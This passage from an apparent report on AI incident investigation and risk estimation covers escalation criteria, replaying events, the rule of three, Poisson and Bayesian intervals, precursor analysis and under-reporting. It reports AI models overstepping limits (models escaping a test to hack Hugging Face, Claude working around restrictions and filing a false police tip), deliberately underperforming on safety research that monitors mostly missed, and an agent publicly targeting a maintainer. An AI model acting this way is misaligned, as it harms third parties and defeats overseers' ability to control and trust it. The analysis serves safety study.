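8. **Near miss:** did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

A "yes" to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even before anyone has confirmed harm. Otherwise, escalation requires both severe harm and spread across borders. Incidents that show lesser signs of a wider problem lead to an alert, and the assessor discards all other incidents.

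| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hackers' use of Claude for espionage; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns that used AI; a network of websites that planted propaganda in chatbots' training data |
| Alert (2) | The exposed Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
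| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework worked best on events with a clear start, severe harm and an identifiable role for AI, such as the espionage case. The harder cases revealed gaps in the framework that current laws share. Most triggers in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require confirmed harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but cannot see what they do next. By the time anyone can prove harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

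Both laws also apply mainly to individual events, so they can fail to cover mass-produced deepfakes and ongoing conditions. Some legal thresholds are also hard to apply quickly. For example, an engineer on call at night cannot easily tell whether a malfunction has infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

Better rules for developers would not catch everything. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that some of the influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found those campaigns.

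The test can help find gaps, but it can't show how often incidents are missed, because the researchers chose the ten incidents, applied their own framework and decided which outcomes were correct. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, met the fifth criterion only because of how the researchers judged their combined harm.

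The allegation in the school shooting case is that OpenAI's systems flagged the violent conversations but the company did not alert the authorities. The framework excludes the case at the first question because AI did not cause the shooting. A hospital investigator following the sentinel idea would probably keep it, because a safeguard had detected the danger and people still died.

### Diseases that countries report from the first case

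The third criterion copies a rule from the World Health Organization. Under its International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, a new type of human influenza, or wild polio, the disease Rutstein used as his example.

One case of a disease like smallpox is enough to justify an investigation because the normal number of cases is zero or close to it. Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so a new case can't be explained as one of the usual cases. A laboratory can also confirm the disease.

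Theft of model weights comes closest to meeting both conditions, because it should never happen and a developer that keeps good access records can often establish that it did. "Assistance with a weapon" is much vaguer, since it could mean repeating a fact from a school textbook or solving a problem that an expert could not. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an agent ignoring one instruction to a model copying itself beyond anyone's reach. A list of AI events for automatic reporting would need a case definition for each item.

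### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's new safety law did not cover the breach. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, considers that a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill before signing the narrower one.

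The law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in at a software company can be alarming without causing any of these. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by late August even OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted California to strengthen it.

The breach is a much better sentinel event than most entries in an incident database. Developers isolate a test to keep the model inside it, so even one escape that did little damage is good evidence that a safeguard failed or was missing. Under RCA2, the plausible worst case alone would have required a full review. Under Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, the developer's loss of control would have triggered immediate escalation.

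An investigator would then build a timeline showing when the models left the test, what they could reach from there, and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed first. Each missed chance to stop them is a possible contributing factor. Instructing the models to stay inside the test would be a weak remedy, because it relies on the models to comply. An alarm that alerts staff would be stronger, and a test network with no route to the outside world would be stronger still.

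California has meanwhile started to assign responsibility. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, and his office later subpoenaed OpenAI as the company disclosed more activity by rogue agents, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) summarises his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

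That claim may be right, but it needs evidence from before July. A written warning from an OpenAI engineer about this test would support it strongly. A general warning that models might one day escape would be much weaker evidence, especially if hundreds of tests with the same warning had ended without trouble. The court can compel OpenAI to produce such documents, which a voluntary review cannot. But engineers who expect lawyers to read their next safety review may write it less frankly.

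### Anthropic's October review

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports a series of smaller events in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

Reviewing the events together, much as RCA2 recommends for near misses, showed that in most of them Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Any one of these events, reviewed alone, could have looked like an odd reaction to an unusual website.

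In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so the actual harm was slight, but in a reasonable worst case, detectives could have questioned an innocent person. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". An investigator should therefore look for both the failure that let the model send the tip and the failure that kept the company from noticing it sooner.

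Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In RCA2's terms, this is a strong remedy because it does not depend on the model's restraint or an employee's attention. It removes the opportunity during tests but does not change the model's tendency to work around restrictions, and customers still give Claude internet access. Tests without that access may also reveal less about how the model behaves with it.

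### Replaying an event

A hospital cannot repeat a patient's night to see what else could have happened, so its investigators have one outcome and must imagine the others. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) makes a similar point about earthquakes and storms, arguing that past events could have gone differently even though actuaries treat past losses as fixed.

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI system to see what else could have happened. Suppose an agent once filled in a form on a website against its instructions. The developer still has the model, the instructions and a copy of the site, and runs the task 200 times. The agent fills in the form in 14 of those runs. Instead of a single case, the developer now has an estimated rate of 7%, with a margin of error from roughly 4% to 11%.

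Replays can also test contributing factors. If the developer removes one ambiguous sentence from the instructions and the agent then fills in the form in only 2 of 200 runs, the sentence probably made the behaviour more likely. A hospital team would have to infer this from interviews.

The 7% applies only to that situation, which the developer chose because something had gone wrong in it. If the situation comes up in one task out of 10,000, the rate over all tasks is about seven in a million, so calling the agent "7% disobedient" would be badly misleading.

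OpenAI went from anecdotes to rates in this way with its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. But the tasks could have been hard, or staff might have remembered only the failures that looked suspicious. OpenAI therefore gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026). The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability research.

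The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. If the safety versions had simply been harder, the older model should have done worse on them too. This makes it much more likely that something about GPT-6 Astra caused the gap.

Investigating a single failure could not have shown that the safety framing made failure more likely. Out of 100 items, the model failed about 90 when the work was framed as safety research, but it would have failed about 84 with the other framing. If the safety framing never prevented a failure, it caused only about six of the 90, and nothing distinguishes those six from the rest. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

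Even with a measured rate, OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. By contrast, a hospital team often has a convincing explanation but no way to measure how often the failure occurs.

### Missing records and missing standards

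Investigators can replay an event only if they have a record of the model's inputs and outputs. Outsiders rarely have one, and the developer may not either, if it deleted its logs to protect users' privacy or learned about the event months later. Without the full conversation, an investigator can try similar prompts, but failing to reproduce the behaviour is then only weak evidence that it didn't occur.

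The model may also have changed by the time investigators examine the incident. Rutstein and colleagues describe the same difficulty with mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear long after exposure to asbestos. By the time a doctor diagnoses it, the workplace may be so different that little can be learned from the case about present conditions. A chatbot can change that much in a few months. Developers could keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, with its settings and tools, much as RCA2 tells hospitals to set aside the equipment. Outside investigators would still need the developer's permission to run the copy, or the legal power to require access.

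Some events are unsafe to repeat in full. For example, a developer who wants to rerun a model's break-in at a real company 200 times has to build an imitation of the company's network. If the model recognises the imitation as a test, it may behave differently, and the measured rate of break-ins could be too high or too low.

A standard of good practice is the hardest thing to supply. Rutstein could call polio preventable because doctors agreed that children should have the vaccine. A surgical team that operates on the wrong patient has broken rules that every hospital accepts. AI developers have no comparable agreement about how completely to isolate a test, how quickly to detect an unintended action, or how long to keep the logs. Two investigators could therefore agree on the facts of the Hugging Face breach but disagree about whether OpenAI neglected a normal precaution or faced a problem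 that no laboratory yet knew how to prevent.

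## Estimating risk from no events or a few

A developer can measure how often an agent makes a mistake by rerunning the task 200 times. Most serious harms, such as fatal crashes, can't be repeated this way, so an analyst has to estimate their rate from the few events that have happened so far, or from none. Statisticians have exact methods for this, but the methods need a figure for exposure and assume that every event was recorded, which is seldom true of incident databases.

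### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a clinic uses an AI scribe in 1,500 appointments and finds no dangerous errors. The scribe may still make them. If every appointment has the same small chance p of a dangerous error, independently of the others, the chance of n appointments without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record becomes less likely as p rises. Analysts usually take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

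(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. This result, called the rule of three, gives the clinic an upper limit of 3/1,500, or one dangerous error in 500 appointments. A hospital group that bought the scribe because of this trial and used it in 100,000 appointments a year could still have 200 dangerous errors a year.

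Robotaxis show how much a clean record depends on exposure, in this case miles driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets. By June 2026 it had no crashes causing serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. It reports a 100% reduction for all three cities, although its charts also include confidence intervals.

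| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes human drivers would have had | Chance of none at the human rate | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there, but the Atlanta record is only weak evidence, because human drivers would have had a clean record over the same distance about one time in seven.

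An incident database usually has no measure of exposure, such as miles driven, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the risk when it contains no incidents of a given kind. Abraham and colleagues label a harm with no recorded incidents "no evidenced occurrence" and ask readers to treat this as absence of evidence, since incidents may have gone undetected.

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe, starting from the same equation as the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher.

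They also asked harder questions, because a real fleet will eventually kill someone.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

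The figure in the second row is so large because precision improves only with the square root of the number of events. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so reducing it to 20% would require data on (1.96/0.20)², or 96, deaths. The mileage in the third row gives the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. If the cars were 5% better than human drivers, the fleet would need 215 billion miles.

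Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Those cars would need 12.5 years to drive the miles in the first row and about 500 years for the last, so they concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone. Driverless cars have since entered commercial service, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, nearly the 275 million in the first row. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody died, and Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. The company says it has not yet driven far enough to test deaths separately.

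The human benchmark has also changed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American death rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and was 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, a fleet would pass the test after 224 million miles without a death. A fleet could therefore pass sooner because human drivers got worse.

### What one event proves

Once an event has happened, the analyst can calculate a range for the expected count, which is the average number of events if the same exposure were repeated many times. Events that occur independently at a steady rate follow the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is λ, the chance of exactly k events is

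P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

An exact 95% interval runs from the λ at which k or more events would have a 2.5% chance to the λ at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For one event, the lower end solves 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, which gives 0.025, and the upper end solves e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives 5.57.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper end divided by lower end |
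|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 220 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 14 |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |

The upper limit for no events is 3.69 here but 3 under the rule of three, because the rule puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end instead of splitting it between both. Using 3.69 instead of 3 raises Waymo's upper limit in Austin to just above the human rate, so the apparent improvement there is no longer statistically significant.

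One event proves that such an event can happen. It can also be strong evidence against a claim that the risk is very low. Suppose a developer says that a model would escape from its test network less than once in a million tests, and one escapes within the first 10,000. If the claim were true, the chance of any escape in that many tests would have been at most 1%, so the claim is probably false. The true rate is still very uncertain. By the interval above, it could be anywhere from one escape in 400,000 tests to one in 1,800.

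Even the refutation needs some care. If 100 developers had each made such a claim, and the true chance of an escape was 1% in each case, about one of them would have had an escape anyway, and the press would write about that one.

With enough exposure and a good benchmark, a few events can be enough to show that one rate is lower than another. Waymo's figures for all its cities imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The interval for three events has an upper limit of 8.77, which is 15% of 58. The cars' rate is uncertain by a factor of 14, but every value in that range is far below the human rate. The count itself is also somewhat uncertain, because Waymo relies on police reports to grade serious injuries and leaves a crash out of this category until it has the report.

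### Adding what was known before

An analyst seldom starts from complete ignorance. Bayesian methods combine earlier knowledge, called the prior, with the new events. For a rate, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work like an imaginary record of a events in b units of exposure. After k real events in n units of exposure, the analyst adds them to that record:

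new a = a + k

new b = b + n

estimated rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for adding as little information as possible, sets a to one half and b to zero. After one event, the expected count is 1.5, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 4.7. After no events it is 0.5, so the estimated rate is never exactly zero.

In an invented example, a new robotaxi company has driven 10 million miles and had one crash with a serious injury. The table shows four estimates of its rate of such crashes, each based on a different prior.

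| Prior | Imaginary record | Serious crashes per 10 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | Half a crash in no miles | 1.5 | 0.11 to 4.7 |
| The cars are probably like human drivers | 2 crashes in 9.5 million miles | 1.5 | 0.32 to 3.7 |
| The cars may be like Waymo's | Half a crash in 45 million miles | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.85 |
| The cars are just like Waymo's | 3 crashes in 271 million miles | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.31 |

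All four estimates use the same crash, but the first is eleven times the last. Nearly all the precision in the last row comes from data on another company's cars, so its narrow interval doesn't show that it is the best estimate.

More data would narrow the gap. If the company went on having one serious crash per 10 million miles until it had driven 100 million, the four estimates would lie between 0.35 and 1.1. Until then, an analyst should publish the result under several priors and explain where each comes from. A prior for robotaxi crashes can at least draw on data from human drivers and an older fleet, but any informative prior for a new harm, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test network, is mostly a guess.

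### Near misses as unfinished accidents

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies precursors, events that complete part of the chain leading to a serious accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which dates from 1979, ranks events at American plants by how likely they were to end in damage to the reactor core. Its analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain and calculate the probability that everything else needed for core damage would have failed too.

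As an invented example, suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The plant needs power to cool its core, and one of its two emergency diesel generators is already broken. The other has a 2% chance of failing to start, and if it fails, there is a 10% chance that operators won't restore power in time to prevent core damage. The probability of core damage, given the storm and the broken generator, is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500.

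The NRC also assesses equipment that was broken while nothing else went wrong. If the generator was broken for three months, and the chance of losing grid power in that period was 1%, the fault added about 0.01 × 0.002, or 0.00002, to the probability of core damage. The NRC counts such a fault as a precursor if it adds at least one in a million, and this one would add twenty times that. Real precursors from 2024 include failures of emergency diesel generators at the Susquehanna and North Anna plants.

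This method gets information from years without an accident. Ten events that each had a one in 500 chance of leading to an accident add up to 0.02 expected accidents, and a rise in that total is a warning long before anyone is hurt. The method works because engineers have records of how often generators fail to start and the NRC maintains a risk model of each plant.

Moltbook's exposed database is a good AI near miss to try this on. Security researchers got into it before any known criminal did. The guesses in this table are invented.

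| What still had to happen for severe harm | Low guess | High guess | What could replace the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals find the database first | 5% | 50% | Tests of how quickly attackers find decoy databases |
| They copy working access tokens | 30% | 80% | Server logs from similar break-ins |
| The company fails to cancel the tokens in time | 20% | 70% | Timed drills, or records of earlier leaks |
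| They use the tokens to do severe harm | 10% | 60% | A list of what the agents could reach; little is known about the criminals' aims |
| All four | 0.03% | 17% | |

An analyst could defend either column, and the results differ by a factor of more than 500, so the total is useless as an estimate. The list of steps is still worth having because it shows what a company could measure, such as how long it takes to cancel stolen tokens.

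Multiplying the steps together also requires each percentage to be estimated given that the earlier steps have failed. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to do a task and another copy to monitor it, and each makes a certain dangerous mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, both copies would fail on one task in 10,000. But a misleading web page that fools the first copy may well fool the second, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. The developer can measure this by replaying tasks in which the first copy failed and counting how often the monitor misses the mistake. Precursor analysis suits this kind of near miss much better than it suits Moltbook, because the safeguard is known and the developer can test it.

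### More reports than expected

Drug regulators often receive reports of a side effect without knowing how many people took the drug, so they compare reports with each other. If an unusually large share of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, the drug may be harming livers.

The same calculation works for AI incidents. Suppose a database has 1,000 incidents, of which 50 involve false medical advice. One chatbot accounts for 40 of the 1,000, and six of its 40 involve false medical advice. The proportional reporting ratio compares that share with the share among all other products:

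(6 / 40) / (44 / 960) = 0.15 / 0.046 = 3.3

A common rule in drug safety flags a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three reports and the result passes a statistical test. A flag, which specialists call a signal, is a reason to read the reports closely, but it is not proof that the product is dangerous.

Small counts can produce absurd ratios. If a product's share of the database suggests 0.05 reports of some harm and one arrives, the observed count is 20 times the expected one. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre reduces such ratios by adding one half to both counts, a technique called shrinkage:

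(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

If we add one half to both the observed and expected counts, one report against 0.05 expected gives a ratio of 1.5/0.55, or 2.7. Twenty reports against one expected, which has the same raw ratio of 20, gives 20.5/1.5, or 13.7. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves ratios towards 1, and moves them most when there is little evidence. It is equivalent to using a gamma prior with a and b both set to one half.

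These ratios depend on what else is in the database. If the chatbot in the example gains 40 incidents about sexual deepfakes, false medical advice falls from 15% to 7.5% of its incidents, and the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.6. The chatbot would no longer be flagged for medical advice, even though its medical advice had not improved.

Regulators review reports of some harms without waiting for a ratio. The European Medicines Agency keeps a list of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious and often caused by drugs. One is toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. Even a single report deserves a review, because the usual cause is a medicine.

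### Finding a group that suffers more

A product that is safe for most users may be dangerous for some, and no single report can reveal this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many public complaint systems have had little effect because nobody designed them to combine reports.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but 25% of the people who report harm, the reports over-represent them by a factor of 2.5.

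Teenagers or their parents may report harms more readily than other users. The method accounts for this by assuming an upper limit, b, on a group's reports per harm relative to the average user's. If the reports over-represent the group by a factor of at least β, its risk is at least β/b times the average. For teenagers, β is 2.5. If they file up to twice as many reports per harm, their risk is at least 2.5/2, or 1.25, times the average. If they might file three times as many, the lower limit is 0.83, and the reports no longer show that their risk is above average.

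An analyst who runs an ordinary test after each new report will eventually find a false pattern. One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use prevents this by imitating a bet. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group. At the odds offered, the gambler can't expect a profit unless the group is over-represented by more than β. The test flags a group when the gambler's money for that group exceeds a fixed amount.

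They tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. They tested 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of any false alarm, so a dollar had to grow to 29/0.10, or $290. Men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to reach it, after 61 to 80 reports depending on β. With two other tests included, the alarm came after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April.

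This was a test on past data, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had government figures on who had been vaccinated, although they had to estimate the number of young men by multiplying the shares for age and sex. They exclude accident catalogues, which mostly collect large one-off events, because the method needs individual reports about one system with a known set of users. A chatbot company could apply the method to its own complaints, but an outsider could not apply it to the six individual self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AIID for 2025, since even the quickest test needed 34 reports.

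### Millions of users, one model

All of these methods are less reliable for AI because they assume that events happen independently and at a steady rate. Unlike a flaw in one driver's judgement, a flaw in a chatbot can affect all its users on the same day. For example, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering changed the model for all its users at once.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations in a year without a catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per billion conversations. But if a catastrophe would most likely come from a faulty update, the updates are the independent trials. If the company released 30 updates that year, the upper limit is about 10% per update. Both calculations are correct, but the first is little help in estimating the risk from the next release.

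Updates also make old evidence less relevant. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, a common practice in car safety research, because each version alone has too few. Most of those miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Still, if the newest version had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. Waymo therefore reviews each version separately before release and uses the crash record as a later check. Chatbot developers may replace a model within months and also change its tools, memory and permissions, so a pooled record is a poorer guide for chatbots.

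Attackers also make risk harder to estimate, because they learn. If 1,000 attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards have failed, the rule of three gives a success rate below 0.3%, but only for more attempts of the same kind. Someone who finds a prompt that works can post it online, and within an hour thousands of people may succeed on their first try. The 1,000 failures may also have shown attackers what not to repeat.

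### When a few cases dominate the losses

Estimating how much harm a typical incident does can be harder than estimating how often incidents happen. Adults' heights vary so little that the average height of five people is a fair guide to the next five. Financial losses, by contrast, often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but make up most of the total.

Suppose that losses from a certain AI scam start at $10,000 and follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails:

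P(loss > x) = (10,000 / x)^1.2

Half of the victims lose less than about $17,800, but the average loss is $60,000, and the worst 1% of cases account for 46% of all the money lost. Only about 12% of losses exceed the average. If an analyst has five cases, there is about a 54% chance that all five are below the true average, which makes the analyst's estimate too low. Occasionally the five include an enormous loss, and the estimate is many times too high.

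If the exponent were 1 or less instead of 1.2, the distribution would have no finite average, and the analyst's figure would tend to keep rising as cases came in. Five cases are far too few to tell which exponent is right.

A severity scale with weights that grow tenfold at each level has the same weakness, because one incident at the top level can outweigh all the others in the database. An analyst with few cases should publish the median and the largest loss, which describe what has happened. To estimate future risk, it is safer to count the losses above some threshold, such as $1 million, and use the Poisson interval for that count. If two of the five cases passed it, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2. This range is wide, but it is the same whether the larger loss was $2 million or $2 billion.

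## Correcting for incidents that were not reported

An interval for the rate of scam losses above $1 million, based on two recorded cases, is valid only if every such loss was recorded. If half of all such losses never reach the database, the true rate is about twice the recorded one. More cases would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the undercount. To estimate the actual harm, an analyst has to know or assume how likely the database was to record each incident.

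### The reporting chain

The probability that an incident is reported is the product of its chances of passing each filter between the harm and the database. Each chance applies only to incidents that passed the previous filter. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Step | Robotaxi kills a pedestrian | Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 100% | 10% |
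| They link it to AI | 100% | 10% |
| They tell a regulator, lawyer or journalist | 100% | 20% |
| The press covers it | 95% | 5% |
| An editor finds the coverage | 95% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 90% | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

A change in the rate at any one step changes the number of incidents recorded. If a new law made employers tell applicants that software had screened them, the rate at the second step might rise from 10% to 50%. The database would then gain five times as many hiring incidents, even if employers wrongly rejected no more people than before.

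*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produce a distinct event to report. The accounts of its incidents all come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none come from the children themselves.

Between the two extremes in the table, Mengesha and colleagues place cases of algorithmic bias that surface through a lawsuit or an academic survey, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet.

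The company behind a system is often the first to know about a failure, but it rarely tells investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against US securities filings and found that the company involved had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. These companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading search result is too minor to matter to Alphabet's investors. The companies may have told a regulator or their customers instead. The sample left out private companies such as OpenAI.

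All 1,901 incidents were already public, so the 1.7% figure does not measure how many others the companies kept to themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as a reporting probability and multiply the number of known incidents by 60. The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks efforts to collect safety data are probably at an impasse unless companies' legal and engineering departments work together more closely.

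### How severity distorts the record

Suppose that AI systems cause 1,000 minor harms and 20 severe ones in a year. If a database records 1% of the minor harms and 50% of the severe ones, it contains ten of each. Severe harms make up half of the recorded cases but only about 2% of all cases. The database therefore overstates how serious a typical incident is, and it also misses half of the severe harms.

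The distortion can also create a false trend. If journalists tire of minor stories and the database records only 0.5% of minor harms the next year, it will contain five minor incidents and ten severe ones. The severe share will have risen from 50% to 67% even though the actual harms did not change.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of AI failures that nobody measured properly, rates 83% of its incidents as critical or high in severity. It attributes this partly to minor failures rarely appearing in court documents or regulatory filings, and partly to its choice of incidents with documented harm. It also classes 19 of its 36 real incidents as "silent", roughly meaning that no ordinary alert revealed them, but this count includes only the silent failures that somebody eventually found.

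Severity does not always make an incident more visible. A suicide is as severe as a robotaxi death, but a family that never opens the chat log has no reason to connect the suicide with a chatbot.

### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars allow a rare comparison between the AIID, which is built on news, and a record that companies must contribute to by law. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts from the two sources and found that the DMV received as many as 22 reports in a month, while the AIID never had more than four self-driving incidents.

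The correlation between the monthly AIID count and monthly collisions was 0.123, so the AIID count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Slow press coverage does not explain the mismatch. Assuming that the AIID lagged by two months gave the best fit, but the correlation was still only 0.199, which is not statistically significant.

The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases that describe how a harm is developing, such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.062), so an analyst with only the AIID data would have done little better than guessing.

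The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but reports 85. Counting back 85 months from February 2025 would put the start in February 2018, so either the dates or the count must be wrong. With either number of months, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to just over 0.3.

News coverage and collisions can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian, and the collisions it reported to the DMV fell almost to zero. The AIID series rose over the following months because coverage had spiked, although the rise was small enough to be chance.

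Part of the mismatch arises because the AIID series includes incidents involving Teslas with a human driver in charge and allegations about how Tesla described its software, neither of which belongs in a list of driverless collisions. A better test of under-reporting would be to look up each DMV collision in the AIID and calculate the share that appears there at each level of severity.

Self-driving cars are also an unusual domain because a few companies run them under permit, collisions leave visible damage, and reporters follow the industry closely. The AIID's coverage of deepfakes or hiring software could be better or worse, and there is no mandatory record to check it against.

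### Multipliers from surveys and audits

The simplest correction multiplies the recorded number by a fixed factor. If one victim in five reports a harm, the factor is five. The factor can come from a survey that asks people about harm whether or not they reported it, or from an audit that checks a sample of cases directly.

Counts from a reporting system that captures most incidents need only a small correction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator, which implies multiplying the reported count by 1.1. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one.

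Fraud needs a much larger correction. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints, which implies about 20 victims for every complaint. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying by 20 gives about 1.24 million victims.

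That total depends on doubtful assumptions. It may be too high, because the complaints describe losses of $7.28 billion, or about $117,000 each, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than the typical victim of mass-market fraud. If a quarter of victims complained, the total would be only 248,000. It could instead be too low, because the 4.8% includes complaints to any government body, and the FBI is just one of them.

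It is also unclear how many of these frauds used AI. Only about 4,400 of the FBI's investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, and multiplying that by 20 gives 88,000. Mengesha and colleagues have low confidence in the harm estimate and do not classify the trend in harm per person exposed.

Multiplying each year's count by the same number to correct for unreported incidents does not change the percentage trend. Complaints about the cryptocurrency fraud rose 48%, from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025, and the increase is still 48% if both counts are multiplied by 4 or by 20. Using the same multiplier for both years is valid only if victims were equally likely to complain in each.

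Small audits give very uncertain multipliers. Suppose a hospital compares 2,000 notes by an AI scribe with the recordings and finds ten harmful errors, of which staff had reported one. The estimated multiplier is 10. But the exact 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from 0.25% to 45%, which gives a multiplier between about 2 and 400.

### Weighting by reporting probability

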